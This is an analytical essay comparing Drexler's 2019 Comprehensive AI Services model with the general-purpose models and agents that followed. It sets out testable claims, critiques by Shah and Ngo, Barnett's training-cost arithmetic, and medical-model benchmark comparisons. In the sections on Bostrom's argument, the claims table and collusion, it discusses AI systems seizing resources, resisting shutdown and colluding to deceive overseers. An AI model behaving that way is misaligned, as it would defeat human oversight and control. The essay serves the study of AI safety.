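# Comprehensive AI Services: the 2019 predictions compared with the general-purpose agents that followed

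## What Drexler's 2019 report proposed

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is a model of how artificial intelligence could become very capable without any single machine becoming a general mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. One system translates, another drives cars, others prove theorems or design spacecraft, and some build new services when there is demand for them. Together, these services could do whatever people wanted from an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Much of the writing on the risks of advanced AI at the time instead considered one general system that acts in the world on its own goals and keeps improving itself.

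Eric Drexler is an American engineer who became known in the 1980s for his work on molecular nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. He wrote on AI as a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at the University of Oxford that closed in April 2024, and has since moved to RAND Europe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the institute, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the picture that Drexler disputed. In the report's acknowledgements, Drexler thanks Bostrom for formulating the hard questions and for providing a place to study them.

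The report began as a series of Google Docs that Drexler shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. It still reads like a set of separate documents, and many of its forty numbered sections, which fill some 190 pages, overlap. In the preface, Drexler admits that his framing of the basic concepts shifted while he was writing and that he made only a modest effort to make the terminology consistent. Readers have to piece together exactly what he meant by "service" or "agent" from several places.

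### The picture he argued against

In the mid-1960s the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly imagined this happening inside a single system, where a program capable of AI research repeatedly rewrites itself, getting better at rewriting each time, until it is far more capable than its makers.

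Theorists commonly model such a system as a rational agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action *a*, the agent multiplies the probability P(*o* | *a*) of each outcome *o* by the outcome's utility U(*o*) and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total, Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*). Theorists justify the model with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that any agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximizing this total for some utility function.

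The worry concerns the intermediate goals a very capable maximizer would pursue. Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Drexler illustrates this with a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, his doctoral adviser, who said in a conversation around 1990 that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible chess would have reason to turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery.

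Drexler uses "AGI agent" to mean a single general system that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world, so it both develops new abilities and uses them. The term is narrower than AGI, since a collection of services might add up to AGI without including an AGI agent. Drexler expects that someone will build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, but he disputes the assumption that high capability has to arrive in that form.

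### Services and bounded tasks

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another piece of software. Inside a self-driving car, for example, the perception system serves the planning system. When a system acts for no client's purposes, Drexler considers it more apt to talk about the system's goals than about services.

An AI service also has limits. A definition on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, bounds the result the system delivers, the resources it uses and the time it takes. "Translate this page" is a bounded task because the work, the computing resources and the waiting time are all limited, while "Make this company as much money as you can, from now on" is not. The bounds don't limit how much ability goes into the task, so designing a jet engine on a fixed budget by a fixed date would also be a bounded task,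 though an extremely hard one.

Bostrom's argument applies to systems with goals that extend indefinitely into the future, because survival and extra resources help achieve those goals. A system whose task ends when a page is finished gains nothing from either, and Drexler expects developers who train for speed and quality to remove any effort spent on them because it is wasted.

Drexler also separates learning from performing, which people do together. AI developers in 2019 typically trained a system, froze it, tested it and then shipped identical copies that no longer changed. The services model keeps this separation at every level of ability. The system that delivers a service does not modify itself, and a different service improves it.

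### How the collection is meant to be general

Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection of AI services has that ability if it includes the service of developing new services, even if every service in it is limited. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating rooms and no existing service does that. On Drexler's account, development services interpret the request, ask questions, propose designs, build and test a system, and then monitor and upgrade it in use. The scheduler becomes another service in the collection.

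Drexler also describes the same idea spatially. Every possible task is a point in a space with many dimensions, similar tasks lie close together, and each service is a tile that covers a region, large for a versatile system and small for a specialist. A task that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a slower, more resource-intensive layer that can produce a new tile. This picture might also work as an engineering method, because a computer can represent tasks and services as vectors (lists of numbers) and find the service whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the task's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|), which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. Drexler notes that the retailer Alibaba already recommended products by this kind of lookup among billions of items and customers. He thinks the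 picture would remain useful even if another technique were used to match tasks with services.

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, Drexler (2019) summarized this as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". This equivalence is a matter of definition. In the report, Drexler says that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide services beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, perhaps as infeasible. The definition doesn't settle whether developers can reach general ability by adding one service after another, or whether they would find this a better route than building one general system.

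### The example of machine translation

Drexler repeatedly uses translation as an example because it separates two things people tend to conflate, the extent of a system's knowledge about the world and the extent of its goals there.

Good translation requires an enormous amount of knowledge. To translate a chemistry textbook or a joke about cricket, a system needs knowledge of chemistry or cricket, and some sense of why the joke is funny. Drexler lists psychology, philosophy, history, geophysics and engineering among the subjects in which deep knowledge could improve a translator, and he sets no limit on any of them. Yet the task is narrow and ends when the system returns the translation. A programmer would write its type as *string → string*, a function from one piece of text to another. The system has no goal beyond translating the text it is given, and making it more intelligent does not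 give it one.

Some of this already existed. In experiments, Google had trained its neural translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs. Its researchers then trained one model, with little modification, on twelve language pairs. That model had the same 278 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as a model for a single pair, and its quality came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. In its internal encodings, sentences with the same meaning were close together whichever languages were involved. Drexler interprets this as a representation of meaning largely independent of any particular language, which the model learned while its task stayed as narrow as before.

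Drexler then argues that developing a translator is also a job with a beginning and an end, so it can be a service too. Nobody has to define translation formally, because the training data, the scoring rule and the limits on computing define the task implicitly.

Drexler expects a wide range of tasks to follow the same pattern as this example but leaves open how wide that range is. He also says that the safety comes from the task. He writes that the risks could be enormous if somebody gave the same broad understanding to autonomous corporations and set them to maximize profit without constraint.

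### Agents as services, and description as advice

The report counts agents that perform tasks as one class of service among others. Its standard example is the self-driving car, which perceives, plans and acts in the physical world. Unlike an AGI agent, the car has a bounded job and fixed software, so it does not learn from its own trips. The manufacturer pools the experience of the whole fleet, trains an improved version centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. With *N* cars on the road, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in roughly 1/*N* of the time a single car would need. Drexler concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe AGI agents, and that people could use services to build such agents.

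On the slides, Drexler labels the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive part is that AI development already produced task-focused products and could keep doing so up to superhuman ability. The prescriptive part is that developers should continue this way because it is safer and no slower. He considered this overlap fortunate because he thought people adopt safety advice more readily when it matches where their field is already heading.

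### What came next

In February 2019, a month after the report, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. It could do a little question answering, summarization and translation, mostly badly, without being trained specifically for any of them. Its 2020 successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and could do many tasks after being given a few examples in its input. With general models like these, a developer trains one large model on broad data and then adapts it to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation models" for them in 2021.

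Chat assistants followed, most famously OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022. Training a model only for prediction does not produce a good assistant, so developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, the attempts are scored, and the model's parameters are adjusted based on the scores. For the early assistants, the scores came from a second model trained on human raters' preferences. From 2024 on, developers also relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming.

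Developers often combine reinforcement learning with end-to-end training, which means training one system on the final result instead of building and training its parts separately. Both methods were well established by 2019, when researchers were using them to train systems that played video games or controlled simulated bodies. Drexler gave them their own section because end-to-end training, if it scaled up to very broad abilities, might produce one undivided system instead of an assembly of parts.

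From 2023 developers began connecting general models to tools such as web search, file editors and programs that run code. "Agent" came to mean a system built on a general model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to complete a task. Unlike in "AGI agent", the word doesn't imply that the system modifies itself or has its own goals. The scaffold, or harness, does much of the work. It consists of the code, prompts and tools around the model, which determine what input the model gets and what its outputs do. For example, when the model produces a request for a web search, the scaffold runs the search and puts the results into the model's next input. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

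By 2025 companies were selling agents as products, with programming as the leading use, and they still were in 2026. In some of these agents, one instance of the model starts others, called subagents, and gives each of them part of the task. Agents are often measured by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need.

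## Which of the report's claims can be tested

Drexler attached almost no dates or probabilities to his model. In his one long calculation, he estimates that a machine costing about $150,000 in 2017 probably already had the raw computing power of a human brain, but this doesn't test his claims about what people would build with it. Testing those requires finding sentences in the report that later events could contradict.

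Many sentences in the report are too loose to test. In section 3.6, Drexler calls it safe to assert that the architecture of complex services will be "neither atomized nor monolithic", which rules out only the two extremes. In the same section he writes that services of different kinds "will or readily could" become largely separate systems, and he later uses the same hedge about advanced services preceding advanced agents. "Will" makes a forecast, which fails if developers do something else, but "readily could" is a claim about feasibility and can be true even if nobody ever tries.

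He commits himself more firmly elsewhere. In section 8.3 he says that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route and an efficient route planner will never translate, because unused abilities cost something and optimization for cost removes them. In section 17.4 he imagines a system that both talks wittily and drives well, and finds it implausible that applying reinforcement learning to one system would be the best way to get there. In section 38.5 he expects diminishing returns from stretching one system across the whole range of human knowledge, and finds it hard to imagine what that would even mean. In section 39.2 he says it would be surprising if any single network architecture were the best one for proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. (An architecture is only the layout of a network, so three separately trained networks with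 the same layout would be enough to surprise him there.)

### Six claims

Most of what can be checked comes down to six claims. The section numbers are those of Drexler's report.

| Claim | Sections | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-focused components beat one broad system. | 8, 17, 38 | At a similar cost, a system built for one task does it better than a general one, and developers keep building separate systems for unrelated tasks. | One trained system matches the specialists in unrelated fields at a competitive cost, and training in one field improves it in others. |
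| General ability comes from coordinating such components. | 38, 39 | The most versatile products consist of distinct parts, and lose their breadth when the coordination goes. | A single model already has the breadth, and the other parts mainly give it tools or speed. |
| AI improves through automated research and development, with no self-modifying agent. | 1, 10 | AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI, spread over loosely connected tasks, and the systems in use stay fixed between releases. | The fastest progress comes from one system that rewrites itself. |
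| AGI agents offer no compelling value. | 12, 27 | Customers get what they want from services with limited tasks, and leaders take AI advice but keep strategic decisions. | Customers choose systems that pursue broad goals on their own because services can't match them, and competition pushes leaders to hand over strategic decisions. |
| Broad knowledge does not bring agency. | 7, 21 | Systems become far more knowledgeable and still do only the task at hand. | Systems with broader knowledge pursue goals beyond their tasks, although nobody trained them to. |
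| Bounded systems need not seek power or collude. | 19, 20 | Systems on bounded tasks don't gather extra resources or resist shutdown, and systems that check each other report faults. | Systems on bounded tasks do gather resources or resist shutdown, or they cover for each other. |

Most of the report's claims need to be read more precisely before evidence can test them. Drexler gives a standard for comparing specialists with one broad system in section 17.3, where he asks whether end-to-end training could scale to extremely broad abilities. He concedes that if it did, with efficient development costs and good product quality, advanced systems might lack the separate parts his argument relies on. A general model that does everything cheaply but badly would not meet that standard. The fair cost comparison is between one general model and all the specialists it would replace, since its developer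 pays for the broad training only once.

Whether general ability comes from coordinated components depends on what counts as a component. Drexler wants components that engineers can identify, separate, and train and test intensively. By that standard, a search engine or a proof checker connected to a model is a component, but a specialized part inside one trained network is not. Yet one of his examples is a translation network in which a managing part sends sentence fragments to a few "experts", chosen from thousands of small networks that specialized on their own during training. If that sort of internal division counted, hardly any large network could be evidence against his claim.

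The claim about automated research has two parts that can be tested separately. Drexler expects diverse, specialized tools to do the research, and he expects that no system will need to modify itself. If a general agent with fixed parameters does most of the work on its successor, he would be wrong about the tools but right about self-modification.

The claim about AGI agents could be trivially true, because Drexler defines them so narrowly that hardly any product qualifies, and a product that isn't sold has not shown its value. Section 12.3 gives a more useful standard, which compares services by their scope, quality and reliability, and by the time, cost and effort of getting them. If systems that act on broad instructions do better by this standard than collections of limited services, Drexler misjudged what makes agents attractive, even if those systems don't meet his definition. The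 essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would do better by similar criteria. Only a transfer of high-level strategy to AI would count against the claim about strategic decisions, because Drexler expected people to hand over missile guidance and financial trading, where speed decides the outcome.

The translator alone is enough to show that a system *can* know a great deal and stay on task. What happens by default is harder to establish. In section 7.5, Drexler says that goals like a person's life goals don't arise directly or naturally from learning even an unlimited range of bounded tasks. Developers can test that by training a system on very many bounded tasks and watching for aims that none of the tasks contained.

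Drexler's position on collusion depends on the circumstances. In section 20.3 he writes that AI systems can more easily deceive people together when there are few of them, they have similar histories and objectives, a partial conspiracy is enough, they decide repeatedly and can see each other's actions, and all of them know this. Collusion is harder when there are many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, making one-off decisions with little view of each other's actions. If copies of a single model collude, that would be consistent with his position, because copies are as similar as systems can be. But Drexler also thought developers would naturally prefer diverse systems, since varied proposers and critics produce better answers, and widespread reliance on identical copies would be evidence against that prediction.

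### Agents were part of the forecast

In section 12.10, Drexler expects AGI unless people prevent it, because so many want to realize the dream. In section 14.8, he mentions the "possibility (or likelihood)" that people will build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as they can. Yet readers often take the model as a prediction that nobody would build AGI agents. Even Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher who summarized the report on LessWrong, wrote that "CAIS suggests that we will not have AGI agents".

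Drexler's testable claims concern how much value autonomous agents add and when they arrive relative to AI services, so the launch of such an agent does not refute him. In the afterword, he expects diverse, increasingly general services at a superintelligent level to come before advanced general agents, and calls this a robust conclusion.

The prediction that services will come before agents is hard to check without a clear line between the two. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why somebody wouldn't build an AGI by combining services as soon as they could. A planning service, a service that carries out plans and an internet connection might be enough. Agents would then arrive at almost the same time as the services, and the world would have no quiet period to prepare its defenses.

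Shah replied that Drexler would not call such a combination of services an AGI agent, because nobody has trained it as a whole toward one long-term goal and people can read the plan before the executor acts on it. By that standard, many of the agents that companies began selling in the 2020s count as services, no matter how much they do unsupervised. This interpretation is weaker when developers train the planner and the executor together on final results, because the system may then not follow the plan that people can read.

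Dai also tried to work out why Drexler expected a gap. His best guess was Drexler's remark that many people think AGI agents require conceptual breakthroughs, while services grow out of ordinary research. Shah agreed that this was a crux and that the arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. He himself expected a gap because the methods of 2019 produced systems that optimized over a limited period, and nobody knew how to make them plan for the long term.

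### Two forecasts from 2019

Shah accepted that services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing. He expected a single agent trained end to end to outperform them later at most tasks, once one could be built. His evidence was that end-to-end training had already beaten structured methods in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. Both he and Drexler predicted an early period in which services thrive, so such a period does little to show which of them was right. Their forecasts differ on what happens once a capable end-to-end system exists and people can compare it with services.

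Shah later drew a distinction that affects how to interpret such a comparison. He took the model to imply poor returns from *task-general* systems but good returns from general *building blocks*. On this reading, a system with a broad understanding of the world that only performs surgery would lose to one specialized for surgery. But translators built on end-to-end neural networks, a very general technique, had already replaced those that first worked out the grammatical structure of each sentence. Shah thought this was consistent with Drexler's account of accelerating research, which depends on better building blocks that improve every service at once.

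General models are hard to place in this scheme because their category depends on how they are used. A large model is a building block when a company adapts it separately for translation, legal research and programming, but a task-general system when it is offered as one assistant for all three. An informative test would therefore compare the adapted versions with the assistant on the same work at the same cost.

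After several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo went further than Shah in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He objected that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

The second half of the dilemma rests on doubts about dividing up work. Ngo's example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, reading and background knowledge, and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He allowed that a powerful system might have modules, but he objected to requiring that people specify or even understand them, when training without that constraint would find better ones. He also pointed out that if any useful internal part counts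 as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and a collection of such services is as dangerous as any other mind.

Ngo noted that even if the work can be divided, people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, unifying them would be more efficient, and more efficient still if the unified system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. He expected such a system to be the kind of AGI that people usually worry about.

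The first half of the dilemma returns when something must coordinate the services. A system that assigns work to all the others needs broad knowledge of the world and the ability to plan and monitor over long periods, so it is much harder to keep bounded than a translator. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of how well such divided systems compete. He also expected companies to remove people from the process to gain efficiency. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive, and the combined system may receive a goal like maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

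Parts of Ngo's forecast can also be tested. He thought the first strongly superhuman AGI would most likely be an agentlike system with open-ended goals, and noted that many researchers expected to get there by training reinforcement learning agents in simulated worlds. The general models of the following years learned first by predicting text, a route that neither he nor Drexler singled out. He was also broadly sympathetic to Drexler's idea that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs "significantly before" any single system could do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as any human. He suggested that AI might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as people do.

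### A test with a deadline

In a 2019 forum discussion about the model's boldest predictions for the next ten years, somebody asked how many years "significantly before" meant, and one contributor proposed a test. It uses a list of cognitively difficult jobs, such as lawyer, doctor, engineer, accountant, trader and chief executive. A job counts as automatable once a publicly accessible AI service lets an equally skilled person do it just as well in under 25% of the time, or lets somebody with little training do it in about the time a specialist used to need. The contributor claimed that over 75% of the jobs would be automatable within 75% of the time until a single superhuman AGI exists. The test makes Ngo's concession precise, but Drexler did not propose it, and the contributor admitted that the three percentages were arbitrary.

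If *A* is the year the single system arrives, and the clock starts at the beginning of 2019, the deadline for the jobs is

2019 + 0.75 × (*A* − 2019).

If AGI arrives in 2031, the wait from 2019 is twelve years, and the deadline for the services, three quarters of the way through, is 2028. If AGI arrives in 2027, the wait is eight years and the deadline was 2025. The services get a lead of three years in the first case and two in the second. Another participant asked why the test used a proportion, since a half-year lead in a two-year wait would hardly be striking. The contributor replied that a test in years would mostly measure people's beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

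The same formula also gives an earliest date for the single system. If the jobs are not yet automatable in year *t*, the claim can be true only if *A* is later than 2019 + (*t* − 2019)/0.75. For example, if they are still not automatable in October 2026, the claim requires the single system to arrive after about spring 2029, and each further year that they are not automatable makes that date sixteen months later. The claim can therefore become harder to believe long before AGI exists, though nobody can settle it until then.

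The test can't distinguish a general model from specialized services, which is a worse problem than its arbitrary numbers. A single general model that helped lawyers, accountants and engineers would pass for every job on the list, and so would a separate product for each profession. Passing would support the forecast that services come first, but not the claim that specialized components beat a broad system. It would also hardly distinguish Ngo's view from Drexler's, since Ngo was broadly sympathetic to that forecast.

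### Comparing forecasts and giving verdicts

The person who opened that discussion had asked for predictions that the services model made fairly likely and its rivals made unlikely. This is the right thing to ask for, and Bayes' rule shows why. For two models D and R and a piece of evidence *E*,

P(D | *E*) / P(R | *E*) = [P(D) / P(R)] × [P(*E* | D) / P(*E* | R)].

Evidence favors one model over the other only to the extent that the two gave it different probabilities, and the difference can be small. A contributor to the discussion guessed that Drexler would give a 15% chance that AI research would move away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within a decade. He guessed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers had worked out much of the older picture of a superintelligent agent, would say 25%. If research stays with those methods, the ratio is 0.85/0.75,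 or about 1.13. Someone who started at even odds would move to 53% for Drexler, so his being right about this would be almost no reason to prefer his model.

How well the evidence supports Drexler depends on which view his is compared with. Each year in which progress comes from large research organizations favors his view over the older picture of one program that rewrites itself into superintelligence. Shah and Ngo expected most of that too, so the evidence favors him over them only if separate components keep their advantage as systems improve.

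Supporters and critics of Drexler's model can both interpret later products in their favor. A supporter can call any chatbot's answer a service, since the network is fixed and the task ends with the answer, but by that standard every product confirms the model. A critic can reject the model because companies now sell "agents", although Drexler counted task-performing agents among the services. Both sides could already claim the same evidence in 2019. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as support for his view that AI would advance suddenly. When a forum participant suggested that general methods would keep overtaking specialized tricks in this way, Shah said he expected much the same, and that Drexler's model had inspired this expectation more than Yudkowsky's had.

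Four verdicts guard against some of this, provided the words keep their 2019 meanings.

- A claim *held* if Drexler's own wording describes what happened and at least one serious rival expected something else.
- It *held in a changed form* if it survives a specific repair that a reader in 2019 would still recognize as the same idea. Matthew Barnett attempted a repair in 2023, when he updated the model to allow for large general models. Whoever gives this verdict has to name the repair.
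- It *failed* if developers had a fair chance to do what Drexler expected and the evidence went the other way. A retreat from "will" to "readily could" does not rescue it, unless somebody shows that the alternative would have been competitive.
- It is *unresolved* if the deciding events have not happened, or if the evidence conflicts and nobody has made the comparison that would settle it.

Drexler's claims extend to superintelligence, but systems built up to late 2026 can test only what he says about the development leading up to it. They can fairly test his claims about what developers build, because he based those on the practice of his day and expected the pattern to continue. On safety, one system that grabs resources during a bounded task shows that the bounds alone did not prevent it, but good behavior by many systems gives little assurance about a much more capable one.

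## Specialized models against general models

The claim that task-focused components beat one broad system rests on two arguments, one about cost and one about learning. On cost, Drexler compares AI systems to vehicles. The design choices that suit a vehicle to one job, such as racing, make it worse at others, such as carrying a busload of passengers. Likewise, the more a developer optimizes a system for the cost of one task, the narrower the system becomes. Drexler adds that no service will need every competence, so most of a fully general system's abilities would be unused overhead in any particular job.

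He doubted that practice at one task helps much with another. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations in parallel, because these bodies of knowledge barely depend on each other, and he expected machine training to divide up in the same way. In 2017 researchers still had trouble transferring skills between similar video games, which strengthened his doubts about training one system on very different tasks. He expected systems to reuse learning by sharing components instead. A self-driving car rarely encounters a child chasing a ball, for example, so it would do well to use a component that had learned about children in places where this is common, such as playgrounds.

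In section 15, Drexler acknowledges critics' warning that building so many systems might be expensive. In section 16, he makes a calculation that later became a problem for his case for specialized models. If a company trains one driving system and installs it in *N* cars, the training cost per car is only 1/*N* of the total. But he applies this calculation only to copies that do similar work.

### One training run for many tasks

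In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies the pace of AI progress, extended the calculation to different tasks. He read Drexler's report as describing a world in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computing as the task allows, so that automation spreads from the tasks that need the least computing to those that need the most. He allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. The approach made sense in 2018, when training budgets were tiny. It stops making sense when adequate performance takes something like 10^25 arithmetic operations per training run. Developers then do better to train one model on broad data and adapt it to each task with a little additional training, known as fine-tuning.

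Suppose there are *N* tasks and a separate model for each costs *s* to train. The separate models cost *N* × *s* in total. A general model costs *F* once, plus *a* to adapt it to each task, for a total of *F* + *N* × *a*. The general model is cheaper when

*N* > *F* / (*s* − *a*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *F* is $1 billion, *s* is $5 million and *a* is $0.1 million. The threshold is then 1,000 / 4.9, or about 204 tasks. For 50 tasks, the separate models cost $250 million and the general model about $1 billion. For 1,000 tasks, the separate models cost $5 billion and the general model $1.1 billion.

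The comparison assumes that both routes reach the same quality, and Drexler's favorite example, translation, weakens that assumption. He stressed that excellent translation takes broad knowledge. Excellent legal research does too. If every specialist has to acquire much of the same broad knowledge to be any good, *s* is no longer small compared with *F*. With *s* at $500 million and the other numbers unchanged, the general model is cheaper from the third task on. Barnett imagined a more extreme case, in which automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion, while general ability costs $999 billion and each adaptation $1 billion. The general model is then cheaper from the second task on.

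But if a task has little in common with the others, the broad training doesn't help much, and adapting the general model costs almost as much as starting from scratch. If *a* is $4.5 million, the threshold rises from 204 tasks to 2,000.

Barnett drew two conclusions about how AI would develop. First, automation could come quickly once somebody had paid for general ability, because almost every task would become affordable to automate at about the same time. He hedged this because generality comes in degrees, and each GPT model had been somewhat more general than the one before. Second, he expected a few firms to do most of the development, because few can pay *F*, and a firm that lags the leader by a factor of a hundred would have practically no market. Most important AI systems would then be modified versions of a handful of base models. A flaw in a base model could spread to everything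 built on it, but Barnett thought this danger was roughly offset because having so few developers might also make the technology easier to control. He considered all this compatible with Drexler's model but a major change to what people should expect from it.

He also called it the opposite of what Robin Hanson had predicted. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long been interested in whether AI progress is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few big improvements instead of a steady trickle (Bergal 2019, *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*). Within weeks of Drexler's report, Hanson applied the question to tasks in *How lumpy AI services?* (2019), asking how wide a range of tasks one system would cover before it became more efficient to use several.

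Hanson answered with an analogy to firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant companies, but most economists now think they were wrong. Firms tend to make what they must coordinate closely with their main decisions or can't easily specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. Without such reasons to be big, smaller firms are usually more efficient. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that writers on AI risk ignored this history and the history of people underestimating how hard it is to build large, unstructured software.

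The analogy is about the cost of coordinating work, but general models are large because different uses share knowledge that the developer pays for only once, during training. A hospital and a law firm can use the same model without coordinating anything. As a result, a few firms can dominate the training of models while thousands of others sell separate services built on them, which fits part of Hanson's forecast and part of Barnett's.

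### The cost of each call

Besides training, the provider pays for computing each time someone uses a model, and a large model usually costs more to run than a small one. Let *s* be the cost of training the specialist and *a* the cost of adapting the general model. Let *c* be the cost of one call to the adapted general model and *d* the cost of one call to the specialist. If someone has already paid for the general model's broad training, the specialist becomes cheaper overall once the number of calls exceeds (*s* − *a*) / (*c* − *d*).

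If, again as an illustration, each call costs one cent with the general model and a tenth of a cent with the specialist, the specialist saves $0.009 per call. It costs $4.9 million more to create, so it pays off after about 544 million calls. An email provider that checks 100 million messages a day would reach that number in less than a week, while a clinic that makes a thousand calls a day would need almost 1,500 years.

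Barnett pointed out that a developer can also adapt the general model first and then compress it. One way to compress it is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large model's outputs. If the whole process costs $0.5 million, that is only $0.4 million more than plain adaptation, and the savings per call cover the difference after about 44 million calls. How far to compress depends on the task. Barnett thought that an AI chief executive might benefit from being as general as possible, whereas acceptable translation needs far less computing.

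Drexler's argument about dead weight applies fully to running costs, so small task-focused models should survive wherever usage is high. In 2019 he listed distillation among the ways to limit how much information an AI system carries. But in Barnett's version, the small model gets its ability from a large general one.

### Medical models

Medicine has a long record of direct comparisons, partly because licensing exams supply questions with known answers. Early comparisons favored Drexler. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) write that training models such as BioGPT on biomedical text gave an unambiguous advantage when general models were small. They tested whether that advantage had lasted as general models grew.

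Their specialist was Med-PaLM 2, which Google made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 for medical questions. The generalist was OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no additional medical training but used a prompting method they named Medprompt. For each exam question, Medprompt finds the most similar questions in a practice set, using the same kind of vector comparison that Drexler suggested for matching tasks with services. It adds them to the prompt with step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote after seeing the practice questions and their correct answers. GPT-4 then answers the exam question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and its most common answer becomes the final one.

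GPT-4 with Medprompt achieved the best results up to that time on all nine sets of medical questions. On MedQA, which has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model, Med-PaLM 2. A follow-up paper, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), gives its score as 90.2%, so it got 9.8% of the questions wrong and Med-PaLM 2 got about 13.4% wrong. Medprompt also needed roughly a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2, which used up to 44 per question.

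The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were different models to begin with. It also compares two ways of adapting a general model, training and prompting, and includes no system built for medicine from the ground up. Nearly all the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells access to GPT-4, and one worked at OpenAI. To avoid fitting their prompts to the test, they set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end, and GPT-4 did marginally better on that fifth than on the rest. The result counts against Drexler mainly because nothing in the method is specific to medicine. Nori and colleagues also applied it to exams in law, accounting, philosophy and electrical engineering. In the cost model, this cut *a* to little more than the price of some practice questions and a longer prompt.

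Medical training helps more when the models are the same size. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) compared medical models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters with general LLaMA-2 models of the same sizes, and the medical models did better on every reasoning dataset. BioMistral, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, scored higher than the LLaMA-2 model of the same size on sixteen of seventeen measures. However, its developers had started from a newer general model than LLaMA-2, so medical training probably doesn't explain all of its lead.

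The same researchers found that GPT-4 did poorly at one narrow task, finding the names of diseases in biomedical text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its reported names that are correct with the share of the true names it finds, was 71.3. The best published system scored 90.0.

Many of the medical models then fell behind because the general models they were built on became outdated. *BRIDGE*, a benchmark built from real clinical records, covers 87 tasks in nine languages, from triage to billing. Its developers tested 95 models on it (*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*). *BRIDGE* (2025) reports that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because their base models were outdated and partly because their medical training data came mostly from journal articles rather than patient records. Larger models consistently beat smaller ones. The simple cost model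 leaves out the aging of base models. A developer who adapts a general model pays *a* again with every new generation, and a customer who skips a round may do better with the new general model as it is.

The strongest counterexample is MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google adapted from its small general models, Gemma 3. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models at interpreting medical images, and that its smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. MedGemma did only slightly worse on general tests than Gemma 3 models of the same size, so the medical training left most of its general ability intact. These are Google's own results, but researchers elsewhere found something similar for text. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested fourteen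 models on 3,076 medical questions. The smallest MedGemma beat three of five small models from other developers, and the 27-billion-parameter version beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3.

Their results also suggest that exam questions are becoming less useful for telling the models apart. The strongest model in the group scored 94.7% on MedQA, 7.7 points above the human experts. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it still scored below the experts' 90%.

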